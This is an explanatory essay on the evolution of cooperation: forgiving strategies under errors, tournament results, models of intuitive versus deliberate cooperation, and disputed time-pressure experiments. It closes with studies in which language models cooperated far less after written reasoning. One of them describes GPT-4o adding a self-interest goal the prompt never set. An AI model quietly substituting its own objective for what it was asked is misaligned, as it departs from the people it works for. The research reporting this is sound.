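In Axelrod's game a player who meant to cooperate always did. Outside the laboratory a delivery arrives late or a message gets lost, and the other side can't tell whether that was deliberate. Tit-for-tat copes badly with this, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for the retaliation, and they go on defecting in turn. Each gets 5 and 0 alternately. A second slip may restore cooperation, or it may turn the alternation into mutual defection, which lasts until the slip after that. If slips are equally likely in both directions, all four combinations of moves become equally common in the long run, however rare the slips are. The players then average

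(3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25

points a round instead of 3, which is what two players tossing coins would get.

One repair is generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates after cooperation and, with probability *q*, after a defection. A higher *q* helps the players recover sooner from a slip, but too much forgiveness invites cheating. In a long game, a partner who cheats once gains 2 points and loses 3 in the next round if the player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. Cheating doesn't pay if 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be at most 1/3. A partner who always defects gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4*q* on average. This is no more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation if *q* is at most 1/2. Both limits must hold, so the best forgiveness rate is 1/3. At that rate, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before one of the players forgives.

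*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) credits this formula to Per Molander and describes a simulation in which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund let 100 rules compete, with the more successful ones spreading. A near copy of tit-for-tat took over at first, but much later generous tit-for-tat replaced every other rule. A strict rule is useful while there are many defectors, but once they are gone, it mainly punishes accidental defections.

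The one-third limit applies when the game is almost certain to continue. If the chance of another round is only δ, retaliation may never come, and the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3δ). That is about a quarter when δ is 0.9, and zero when δ is 2/3. If a player gives up *c* to cooperate and the partner gains *b*, the limit is 1 − *c*/(δ*b*), which *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) also derives for large populations. Players can therefore forgive more often when cooperation is worth more and the relationship is likely to last. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* finds that the most generous rule that still keeps out a lone defector must forgive less often when trouble with one partner affects a player's dealings with others.

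Nowak and Sigmund also studied a second repair, called win-stay, lose-shift. The player repeats their last move if it earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0. If one of two cooperating players defects by accident, that player earns 5 and defects again, while the partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so they return to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection.

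The next table shows each rule's long-run average points per round. In the first column of figures, two players use the same rule and each move goes wrong 1% of the time. The other two columns are for a match against a player who always defects, with no mistaken moves.

| Rule | With a copy of itself | Against a constant defector | What the defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 0 | 5 |
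| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim | 1.03 | 1 | 1 |

The rules that recover best from accidents also lose the most to a defector. Generous tit-for-tat is a good compromise, since a defector gets less from it than two generous players get from each other. Win-stay, lose-shift narrowly fails that test because, with these payoffs, a player who cheats gains 2 points and then loses exactly 2 in the single round of mutual defection. It passes only if mutual cooperation is worth more.

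Selection doesn't always lead to cooperation, even when forgiving rules are available. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) simulated a game in which players take turns and sometimes make errors. Depending on the conditions, the population ended up with constant defection, with grim, or with a cooperative mixture in which a rule called Forgiver was most common.

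### How people play when moves go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested whether people discover such rules. They paid 384 volunteers at Harvard to play a series of repeated games, each with a new partner. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing. In the main conditions, the computer reversed one choice in eight. Players learned when their own choice had been reversed, but not when their partner's had. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the condition.

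The researchers estimated which of 20 rules people were using, then simulated how many points per game each rule would earn against that mixture. The table gives the share of rounds in which people cooperated toward the end of the session and the expected points for four of the rules. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row.

| Benefit to partner | Rounds with cooperation | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-two-tats | Always defect |
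|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | −1.25 | 2.40 | 1.53 | 3.73 |
| 4 | 49% | 6.92 | 8.71 | 8.69 | 8.53 |
| 5 | 61% | 13.27 | 14.64 | 14.65 | 11.33 |
| 8 | 59% | 28.13 | 29.01 | 29.67 | 21.04 |

When the benefit was 3, constant defection was the most common rule and the most profitable. It was also the only equilibrium, because errors ruled out the cooperation that could otherwise have been stable at continuation probabilities of 2/3 or higher. With a benefit of 5 or 8, even people who always cooperated would have earned more than people who always defected, because most other players cooperated conditionally.

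In the three conditions where cooperation could be stable, the most common cooperative rules waited for two or three defections before retaliating. In these conditions, and in another with fewer errors, people cooperated after a partner's first defection 63 to 77% of the time, compared with 13 to 42% in similar games without errors. Many said they had taken the first defection for an accident. Players showed no sign of using win-stay, lose-shift, even in the condition where it is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues had suspected that people would find it strange to cooperate right after mutual defection, as this rule requires.

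This patience seems to have been more strategic than kind, since how much money people gave to a stranger in a separate task didn't predict how lenient they were. Players could still have earned slightly more by defecting in the first round and then acting leniently, because lenient partners would have let the first defection pass. Hardly anybody did this, which cost them at most about 5%. The 23% of people who seem to have always defected when the benefit was 8 made a more expensive mistake. Some of them almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more.

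The games lasted eight rounds on average, which is too short to tell apart rules that differ only in how long a player keeps punishing a defection. The main result did replicate in the one later attempt listed on FORRT's page on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, part of an atlas of replications. Players took 1.3 seconds per choice on average, so whatever rules they followed can't have involved much calculation.

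### The same game in thousands of environments

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran about 45,600 tournaments, each with a random selection of entrants from 195 rules in a software library. In some tournaments, matches had a fixed length of up to 200 rounds, while in others they could end after any round. In half of the tournaments, moves sometimes went wrong. The main analysis of errors and uncertain endings kept only tournaments where the chance of an error and the chance of the match ending were each at most 10% per round.

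No rule did well everywhere. Glynatsi and Knight found that tit-for-tat didn't make the top 15 in any type of tournament. In the standard type, with a fixed length and no errors, it typically finished about a third of the way down. Axelrod had drawn four pieces of advice from tit-for-tat's victories: don't try to outscore your partner, don't be the first to defect, return both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. Glynatsi and colleagues found that the value of this advice depends on the environment.

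Not defecting first worked well when matches were long and moves were reliable. In standard tournaments, rules that cooperated more tended to rank higher, with a correlation of about 0.32. When moves sometimes went wrong, the correlation was about as strong but negative. This may be because many of the 195 rules defect permanently after a single defection, even an accidental one, and a rule that keeps cooperating with them loses. The winner usually cooperated about as often as the average entrant, whatever that average was.

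Winners were also more forgiving in tournaments with errors, which fits the case for generous tit-for-tat. In tournaments without errors, many winners never cooperated immediately after being exploited. The results across all entrants give forgiveness less support. Rules that cooperated after being exploited ranked lower in every type of tournament, and this disadvantage was smaller with errors only after the analysis accounted for other traits.

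Sophisticated rules that exploited some partners did well. Ten of the top 15 rules in standard tournaments were programs that Glynatsi and colleagues had helped to train by trial and error for an earlier study. That study showed that such programs cooperate with strong partners and exploit weak ones. Part of their success came from training against opponents from the same library. But programs trained with errors also did well without them, so they had learned something more general. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, likewise found that rules with long memories did well in evolving populations. Rules designed to extort a larger share from every partner did poorly in the tournaments, possibly because they couldn't return to cooperation with partners that retaliated.

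These results make it hard to defend any fixed cooperative rule as good in general. They better support cooperating at first and then adjusting to what the other players do. How far back an agent should look when adjusting is a separate question.

### Unfamiliar games with missing payoffs

All these rules rely on knowing the game and meeting the same partner again. The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that simple rules could cope with competitive opponents: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." In *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020) tested whether they could in two-player games played only once.

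They generated games at random, with 2 to 20 possible actions for each player, and hid up to 80% of the payoffs. The players filled the gaps with guesses based on the payoffs they could see. In some environments the two players' payoffs tended to rise and fall together, in some they were unrelated, and in some one player's gain was usually the other's loss. Ten rules competed, each playing 25,000 games in each environment against every rule, including itself. Most of the rules were ones that earlier experiments had found people using:

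- **Level-1** treats all the opponent's actions as equally likely and picks the action with the highest average payoff for oneself. It ignores the opponent's payoffs. A variant first rules out actions that would never be good for the opponent.
- **Level-2** and **level-3** pick the best reply to a level-1 and a level-2 player.
- **Joint payoff** looks for the outcome with the highest total for both players and picks the action that could lead to it.
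- **Best worst case** picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, and **best best case** the action with the highest possible payoff.
- **Equality** aims for the outcome with the smallest difference between the players.
- **Equilibrium** plays a Nash equilibrium, choosing the one with the highest joint payoff if there are several.
- **Random** choice served as a baseline.

The table gives average payoffs over all game sizes and amounts of missing information, first against all ten rules and then against whichever rule was worst for the player. Zero is the average payoff in the games.

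| Rule | All opponents: shared interests | Unrelated | Opposed | Worst opponent: shared interests | Unrelated | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 40.6 | 25.7 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 22.2 | −23.5 |
| Joint payoff | 44.8 | 20.4 | 3.4 | 10.7 | 7.1 | −9.8 |
| Best worst case | 23.7 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 16.2 | 14.5 | 3.8 |
| Equilibrium | 43.1 | 18.7 | 1.9 | 9.4 | 6.0 | −8.7 |
| Random | 7.3 | 0.9 | −4.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −15.3 |

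Level-1 and its variant were the best all-round rules. They beat equilibrium play on average except where interests were shared, and there the joint-payoff rule did slightly better than equilibrium play with much less calculation. Level-1 did well partly because it averages payoffs, which reduces the effect of a wrong guess about any one of them. A single wrong guess can completely change equilibrium play. When interests were opposed and only a fifth of the payoffs were missing, equilibrium play led to the same action as it would have with full information less than 20% of the time.

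The comparison was somewhat unfair to equilibrium play. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig left out equilibria in which players randomize, because these are very hard to compute, and had the equilibrium player choose at random when a game had no other kind. This happened in 93% of games with opposed interests and 20 actions. When they counted only games that had a suitable equilibrium, equilibrium play joined the top group on average payoff in all three environments. But a simpler rule always matched it, and equilibrium play still did worse than level-1 against the worst opponent.

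This is good evidence for simple rules but much weaker evidence for cooperative ones. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a level-1 player defects because defecting averages 3 points and cooperating averages 1.5. The equilibrium and best-worst-case players also defect. Of the ten rules, only joint payoff always cooperates, since mutual cooperation has the highest total. It did best where interests were mostly shared, and it did very well against copies of itself, so it could take over a population once enough players used it. But its good average came from all kinds of games, few of them social dilemmas, and it did badly against some opponents. An agent that cooperates by default in unfamiliar games is assuming that most of them involve more shared interest than conflict.

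### When cooperative rules lose

A known last round undermines cooperation through the backward reasoning described earlier, and players can profit from that reasoning without carrying it back to the first round. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players get 30 points each, but if one of them defects in the last round, that player gets 32. In the tournaments of Glynatsi and colleagues, two programs that knew the match length and defected in the last two rounds finished in the top 15 in standard tournaments, and in the top five in tournaments where moves sometimes went wrong. They lost their advantage when the length was uncertain.

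When players are strangers who won't meet again, the continuation probability is near zero and a cheat can't be punished. With these payoffs, cooperation can in theory be sustained down to a continuation probability of 0.5, but in practice cooperative rules can start to lose well above that. Glynatsi and Knight found that defecting rules came to dominate once matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, a continuation probability of 0.9 and an average of ten rounds. The theoretical limit assumes a partner who cooperates at first and always punishes defection. Many of the entrants did neither, and in short matches a defector could exploit the lenient ones before they reacted.

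Unconditional cooperation fails against exploiters however long the game lasts, because a partner who always defects gets 5 points every round and is never punished. Conditional rules limit the damage to the first round or so, but they also need other cooperative players to do well. A single tit-for-tat player among constant defectors gets 9 points from each ten-round match, while the defectors get 10 from matches with each other and 14 from a match with the tit-for-tat player. With two or more tit-for-tat players, the outcome depends on how often they meet. At ten rounds a match, tit-for-tat scores higher than constant defection if more than one in seventeen of its matches is with another tit-for-tat player.

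## When does it pay to cooperate without thinking, and do people do it?

The thresholds for repeated games assume that players know how likely another round is, but usually they have to guess. A traveler who helps a stranger far from home will probably never see that person again, but might. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) argues that this uncertainty can make cooperation worthwhile even in encounters that look like one-shot games.

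### Two mistakes with unequal costs

When a player doesn't know whether a game is one-shot or repeated, cooperating wastes a single favor if the game turns out to be one-shot, but defecting can destroy a whole relationship if it turns out to be repeated.

In the main example of Delton and colleagues, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 3. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat. In a one-shot game, cooperating leaves the player 1 point worse off than defecting would. In a repeated game that lasts five rounds on average, two cooperators earn 2 points a round each, or 10 in total, while a player who always defects gets 3 points in the first round and nothing afterward. Defecting by mistake therefore costs 7 points, and cooperating is the better bet whenever the chance of a repeated game is above one in eight. More generally, if cooperation costs *c* and gives the partner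 *b*, and repeated games last *L* rounds on average, cooperating with such a partner pays when the chance of a repeated game is above

*c* / [(*b* − *c*)(*L* − 1)]

Delton and colleagues tested the argument by evolving populations of 500 simulated agents for 10,000 generations. In the example, half of the pairs met once and the other half met repeatedly. Each agent saw a number that tended to be higher in repeated games and used it to judge which kind of game was more likely. It then either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout. The probability that an agent would cooperate after concluding that a game was one-shot could evolve. It started near zero, in line with textbook rationality.

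| Average length of repeated games | Chance that a game judged one-shot is really repeated | Chance above which cooperating pays | Evolved cooperation in games judged one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 16% | 12.5% | 87% |
| 10 rounds | 16% | 5.6% | 96% |
| 10 rounds | 7% | 5.6% | 47% |

The formula gives the values in the third column, and in each row the agents' chance of being wrong is higher than that value. In the last row, agents cooperated almost half the time even though their judgment that they would never meet again was right in 93% of cases.

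In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but how much evidence they needed to believe a game was one-shot could evolve. They evolved to cooperate in about 60% of one-shot games and to defect in only 1% of repeated ones. The best possible evidence cutoff for ten-round games gives 66% and 0.8%, so selection came close to it. The agents earned more by judging their situation less accurately than they could have.

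Cooperation in one-shot games evolved in most of the settings Delton and colleagues tried, with one-shot games making up from 10% to 90% of the total. It failed to evolve mainly where repeated games were too short or offered too little benefit for reciprocity to evolve either. When moves could go wrong, it dropped substantially only if 90% of games were one-shot. Delton and colleagues think that even 10% is far too high for the small bands in which humans evolved. An agent that deals mostly with strangers online can't assume that one-shot games are so rare.

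One weakness of the simulation is that agents could choose only between tit-for-tat and permanent defection. A more cautious player could cheat a tit-for-tat partner once and cooperate from then on. In the five-round example, this saves 1 point at the start but loses 3 points to retaliation if there is a second round, which has an 80% chance. The cautious player then loses 1.4 points on average in a repeated game instead of 7, so cooperating from the start is better only if the chance of a repeated game is above 42%. The 16% in the table would no longer be enough. If partners use the grim rule and never cooperate again after being cheated, the original calculation stands. The error-cost argument is therefore strongest where a bad first impression is hard to repair. Matthew Zefferman challenged the conclusions of Delton and colleagues in 2014, and Delton and Krasnow replied in *An independent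 replication* (2014) that he had reproduced their result.

### Adding a price for thinking

Agents in these simulations can consider the evidence for free. Adam Bear and David Rand made thinking costly in *Intuition, Deliberation, and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2016). Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, and Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, set out the model again and extend it. Each encounter goes as follows:

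1. With probability *p* the game is repeated, and otherwise it is one-shot. The agent doesn't yet know which.
2. The agent faces a cost of deliberating, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It might be low on a quiet afternoon and high in an emergency.
3. If the cost is no higher than the agent's threshold *T*, the agent pays it, learns which game this is, and gives its response for that game.
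4. If the cost is higher than *T*, the agent gives its intuitive response, which is the same for both games.

Evolution can change the threshold, the intuitive response and the two responses after deliberation. Cooperating means playing tit-for-tat, and defecting means defecting in every round. A player who cooperates gives up 1 point, and the partner gains 4.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the partner cooperates | Only the agent cooperates | Both defect |
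|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Repeated, average per round | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row has zeros because the repeated game goes on forever, so one exploited opening round makes no difference to the average.

An agent that recognizes a one-shot game should defect, because this saves 1 point whatever the partner does. In a repeated game it should cooperate if its partner will. An agent that already cooperates by intuition therefore gains from deliberating only when the game turns out to be one-shot, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The expected gain is 1 × (1 − *p*), and so the best threshold is

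*T* = 1 − *p*

Among partners who cooperate in repeated games, an agent that doesn't deliberate gains 3 points by cooperating if the game is repeated and loses 1 if it is one-shot. If *p* is the probability that the game is repeated, cooperating is better when 3*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.25. For other payoffs the condition is *p* > *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the cooperator gives up and *b* is what its partner receives. Above that threshold, a population of "dual-process cooperators", which cooperate by intuition but defect when they recognize a one-shot game, resists invasion. A population of agents that always defect and never deliberate also resists invasion, whatever the value of *p*.

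To decide which of the two evolution favors, Bear and colleagues ask which earns more when each makes up half the population. Compare the two types' total points from meeting one partner of each kind. Dual-process cooperators gain 3*p* from repeated games with one another. They lose 1 point whenever they cooperate in a one-shot game, which over the two meetings costs 2*p*(1 − *p*). Deliberation costs them another (1 − *p*)². The losses add up to 1 − *p*², so dual-process cooperators come out ahead when

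3*p* > 1 − *p*²

which is true when *p* is above about 0.303. Bear and colleagues likewise put the switch at 0.3.

| Chance that a game is repeated | One-shot games in which a dual-process cooperator cooperates | Its average payoff | Average payoff of a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.415 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 1.06 | 0.48 |
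| 0.8 | 80% | 1.34 | 0.32 |

Dual-process cooperators cooperate in one-shot games only when deliberating would take too much time or effort, so deliberation can lower their cooperation in those games but never raise it. As repeated games become more common, these agents gain less from deliberating.

### Unreliable thinking and informative hunches

Bear and Rand assumed that deliberation always identifies the game correctly. Bear, Kagan and Rand relaxed this assumption. Suppose deliberation is right 90% of the time. An intuitive cooperator who deliberates then saves an average of 0.9(1 − *p*) points by defecting in one-shot games. But it sometimes mistakes a repeated game for a one-shot game and loses the 3 points from mutual cooperation. If the partner cooperates, this loss averages 0.3*p* points. The saving and the loss are equal at *p* = 0.75, so if more than three quarters of games are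 repeated, this agent does best by never deliberating, even when thinking takes almost no effort. Larger benefits from cooperation also make deliberation less attractive, because a mistaken defection then loses more points.

They also allowed intuition to pick up cues about which game the agent is in, such as whether a stranger has a familiar accent. If intuition is accurate enough and repeated games are neither very rare nor very common, evolution favors agents whose first impulse differs between one-shot and repeated games. Deliberation can then increase cooperation by correcting a mistaken impulse to defect on someone the agent will meet again. But when repeated games are common, evolution still favors agents that ignore the cue and cooperate on impulse in both games because, as Delton and colleagues argued, an agent loses more by defecting on someone it will meet again than by doing a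 favor that is never returned.

Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen (2017) raised a more serious challenge in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation*. Bear and Rand had found that evolution never favors "dual-process defectors", which defect by intuition and switch to cooperation after recognizing a repeated game. Jagau and van Veelen showed that this result depends on every cost of deliberation being equally likely. With other distributions of costs, dual-process defectors can evolve too. A Tinbergen Institute seminar notice (2016) for a talk by Jagau mentions hump-shaped distributions, such as the normal distribution.

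A small calculation shows why the distribution of deliberation costs matters. Suppose 20% of games are repeated. An intuitive defector gains from recognizing a repeated game only if its partner also deliberates and switches to cooperation, so deliberation is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points times the chance that the partner deliberates. If all costs from 0 to 1 are equally likely, a partner that deliberates at costs up to 0.5 does so half the time, so the agent should deliberate only at costs up to 0.3. The partner should then lower its own limit to 0.18, and so on down to zero. Now suppose deliberating costs 0.3 in nine games out of ten and more than 1 in the tenth. If partners deliberate in the nine lower-cost games, deliberation is worth 0.54, so the agent should deliberate in them too. In the tenth game, intuitive cooperation would gain 0.54 on average from repeated games and lose 0.8 from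 one-shot ones, so the agent should defect intuitively.

Under these assumptions about the effort of thinking, dual-process defection is stable until about 27% of games are repeated. If thinking takes little effort in only half of games, it is stable up to 40%, a range in which dual-process cooperation is also stable. So the model doesn't show that experience must produce a cooperative habit, even where cooperation is often beneficial.

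Whether dual-process cooperation spreads also depends on how agents meet and learn. Mosleh and Rand placed agents in networks where they played only with their neighbors, and found that having fewer neighbors helped dual-process cooperators because similar agents clustered together. *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) changed the learning rule and found that having fewer neighbors made it harder for dual-process cooperation to take over. Intuitive defection still prevailed when repeated games were rare, and dual-process cooperation when they were common.

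### Cooperating without checking the price

In all these models, thinking is private. If others can see someone hesitate, cooperating without thinking may be beneficial for a different reason. People tend to trust a colleague who agrees at once to read a draft more than one who first asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak explain this with the envelope game in *Cooperate without looking* (2015).

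In each round, the first player gets an envelope containing the size of the temptation to defect, and can open it before choosing. The second player sees whether the first player looked and what they did, then either continues the relationship or ends it.

Suppose cooperation earns each player 1 point a round. If the first player defects, the second player loses 5 points, and the first player earns 2 points in four rounds out of five and 10 in the rest. If the second player is willing to continue, there is an 80% chance of another round, so lasting cooperation is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points to the first player. A first player who looks at the payoff from defecting before choosing will therefore defect when it is 10. The second player would then average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 points a round, which is worse than having no partner, so the second player does better to leave anyone who looks.

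With such a partner, a first player who looks has lost the relationship and may as well defect, which earns 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points on average, less than the 5 from cooperating without looking. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium whenever the *average* temptation is no greater than the value of the relationship, but cooperating after looking is an equilibrium only if the *largest* temptation is no greater than that value. When a relationship is worth more than the average temptation but less than the largest, only players who don't look can sustain cooperation. Hoffman and colleagues simulated players who learn from their payoffs, and many populations ended up cooperating without looking. Others ended up with constant defection, which is always an equilibrium too. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) shows how a similar kind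 of trust can arise between players who meet only once.

The signaling account therefore predicts that people should calculate less when someone is watching, while the account based on the effort of thinking does not. Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand tested this prediction in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (2016). Participants first decided whether to help another person at a cost to themselves. In one experiment they could choose whether to find out the exact cost before deciding, and in the other the researchers measured how long they spent considering it. Another participant then decided how much money to trust them with. People were more likely to help without calculating when that participant could see how they had decided. Those who helped this way received more trust and behaved more trustworthily with the money. In their 2018 review, Evans and Rand also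 conclude that people trust quick cooperators more than slow ones.

This kind of signal works only if observers can see the decision process and it is hard to fake. Hoffman and colleagues cite slower reactions, wider pupils and blushing as signs that someone is calculating. The signal also doesn't have to benefit anyone. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) models people who judge one another's contributions to a joint effort. Its conditions for a stable outcome don't depend on how much the contributions help, so people may contribute, and earn trust for it, even when the contributions are useless.

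### What happens when people have to hurry

David Rand and colleagues proposed the social heuristics hypothesis to explain human behavior in a similar way to the Bear-Rand model. Under this hypothesis, behavior that usually benefits people in daily life becomes automatic, and deliberation adjusts it to the situation. Since cooperation is usually beneficial, people should cooperate more in one-shot games when they have less chance to think. Deliberation should make little difference in games where cooperating can be in a player's own interest.

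The best-known evidence comes from Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), whose title Li and Shirado adapted for their study of language models. Participants played the four-person public goods game in which the pool doubles. Those who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than those who had to wait at least ten seconds. Other researchers soon had trouble repeating this result. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (2014) reported a first experiment and four direct replication attempts, none of which showed the effect.

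*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. The studies encouraged people to decide intuitively through time limits and other methods, such as a distracting second task or instructions to trust their intuition. When people always earned more by defecting, cooperation was 17.3% higher in the conditions that promoted intuition. When cooperating could earn them more, there was no significant difference. In APS's summary, Rand calls this contrast, rather than the overall increase, the key finding. Three statistical tests showed no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

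### The argument over slow participants

Samantha Bouwmeester led a joint replication by 21 laboratories, published in 2017. The laboratories had registered their methods in advance, and about 3,600 people took part. The table shows how much more of their money people contributed under time pressure than after a forced delay, in percentage points.

| Participants included | Original experiment | 21 laboratories |
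|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to a condition | 8.6 | −0.37 |
| Only those who kept to the time limit | 15.31 | 10.37 |

The two rows differ so much because 65.9% of the people under time pressure took longer than ten seconds. In the delay condition, only 7.5% answered too early. The laboratories' planned main analysis included everyone and found no effect.

Excluding participants who miss the deadline can make time pressure seem to increase giving when it doesn't. Suppose a third of people decide quickly and give 60% of their money, the rest decide slowly and give 45%, and time pressure has no effect on what anyone gives. If only the quick deciders meet the deadline, the time-pressure group averages 60%. Nearly everyone can wait ten seconds, so the delay group averages 50%. The ten-point difference is about what the laboratories found. Quick deciders may differ from slow ones in many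 ways, including how well they understood the game.

Including participants who missed the deadline also has a drawback, which Mosleh and Rand stress. If two thirds of the group told to hurry didn't, the average would greatly understate any real effect on the remaining third. A true effect of ten points on that third would still appear as about 3.4 points overall, but the laboratories found an effect slightly below zero. The replication is therefore good evidence against a large effect of this procedure, but weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone decided within ten seconds. Mosleh and Rand cite a later preregistered experiment that solved the problem of missed deadlines and found more cooperation under time pressure than after a delay.

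Later summaries reached different conclusions. Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, extended the earlier analysis to 91 experiments on games where cooperation can't pay, and presented the result as further support for the hypothesis. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues analyzed 82 experiments with 29,315 participants in *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited* (2020). They found a positive average effect, but it was much weaker than earlier summaries had reported and depended entirely on six experiments that told participants to rely on emotion instead of reason. Without those six, they found no statistically detectable effect.

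Those six experiments are hard to interpret. People told to follow their feelings in a game about sharing money may take this as a request to be generous. The instruction also changes both what people think about and how much they think, so it is a poor test of whether they cooperate out of habit when they don't deliberate.

### Which kind of thinking, and about what

Other ways of limiting deliberation have sometimes reduced cooperation instead. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2021) found this when participants had to do a second task while they played. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016) found that extreme time pressure, and tasks that tire people's self-control, made choices more selfish. It suggests that people need at least a moment to recognize that an unfamiliar game resembles a situation they know. With less time than that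 they would be selfish, with a little more they would follow their habit of cooperating, and with plenty they might reason their way out of it. This could reconcile some of the conflicting results. But because it allows a shorter deadline to either raise or lower cooperation, it is hard to refute unless researchers say beforehand where the turning point lies.

The effect of deliberation also depends on what people are deliberating about. Kessler and colleagues conclude from their experiments that charities which do little good with each dollar should ask for quick decisions, while efficient ones should encourage donors to think. Their results suggest that thinking makes people's giving more responsive to how much good it does, rather than making them selfish. Wim De Neys objects more broadly to attributing a choice to intuition alone or deliberation alone, since people can often reach the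 same answer either way.

Studies that compare fast and slow decisions without imposing a time limit need particular care, because a decision can be slow either because the person is calculating or because the options seem about equally good. Goeschl and Lohse urge caution with evidence from time pressure for related reasons. The same caution applies to Gallotti and Grujić (2018), who fitted a model of decision times to repeated prisoner's dilemmas in *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*. They inferred that people at first lean intuitively toward cooperation, more so after good experiences and less so after bad ones, but that deliberation soon becomes dominant.

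Valerio Capraro's review *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) extends the hypothesis to every one-shot game. It proposes that intuition leads people to play an equilibrium of the game's real-life counterpart, while deliberation leads them to play an equilibrium of the game itself. But the real-life counterparts are often repeated games, which have many equilibria, including defection. Without independent evidence of which equilibrium people are used to, the proposal is compatible with both cooperative and selfish intuitions.

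Together, the experiments suggest that limiting people's time or attention changes their average cooperation in one-shot games by a few percentage points at most, and possibly not at all. This is a problem for the social heuristics hypothesis and for the Bear-Rand model as a description of people, since both imply that deliberation should reduce cooperation in these games. It is much less of a problem for the error-cost argument. The agents in Delton and colleagues' model cooperate even though they think as carefully as the evidence allows, so the argument predicts generosity in one-shot games whether or not people are in a hurry.

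## Do language models cooperate less when they reason?

The first experiments that made a language model reason before answering produced a much larger change in cooperation than the experiments that made people hurry. Li and Shirado had OpenAI's GPT-4o play their four-person public goods game once, with 100 points to contribute or keep. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered at once, but in 33% when it first wrote out fifteen steps of reasoning.

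This is the clearest sign that reasoning itself can lower cooperation, because the model stayed the same. Most other early comparisons also switched to a differently trained model. Several later comparisons found little change in cooperation or an increase.

### GPT-4o with written steps

Li and Shirado set the number of reasoning steps in advance and asked again whenever the model wrote too many or too few. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o clarified its objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and of keeping, compared them, and made sure to protect its own interest. Most of the drop in cooperation had happened by five or six steps, and longer chains made little difference.

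The final step in that trial matters because the prompt contained the rules and a question about which option the model chose, but no instruction to earn as much as possible. Keeping is correct in a one-shot game for a player who only wants points, so the model's reasoning could be free of errors and still depend on a goal the model had added. One example can't show how often this happened.

In a second test, GPT-4o answered and then got a message telling it to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and respond again. This reduced its cooperation by 57.7%. The result is harder to interpret, because a request to answer again can suggest that the first answer was wrong. A model that switched its answer in half of all trials for that reason alone would go from 96% cooperation to 50%. To separate this effect from the effect of reflection, one could also ask a model that had first kept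 its points to reconsider.

### Four pairs of models

Li and Shirado then compared four ordinary models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers, running 100 trials of each game. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none and has no say in the decision. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player can keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who receives double.

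| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given, dictator game | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

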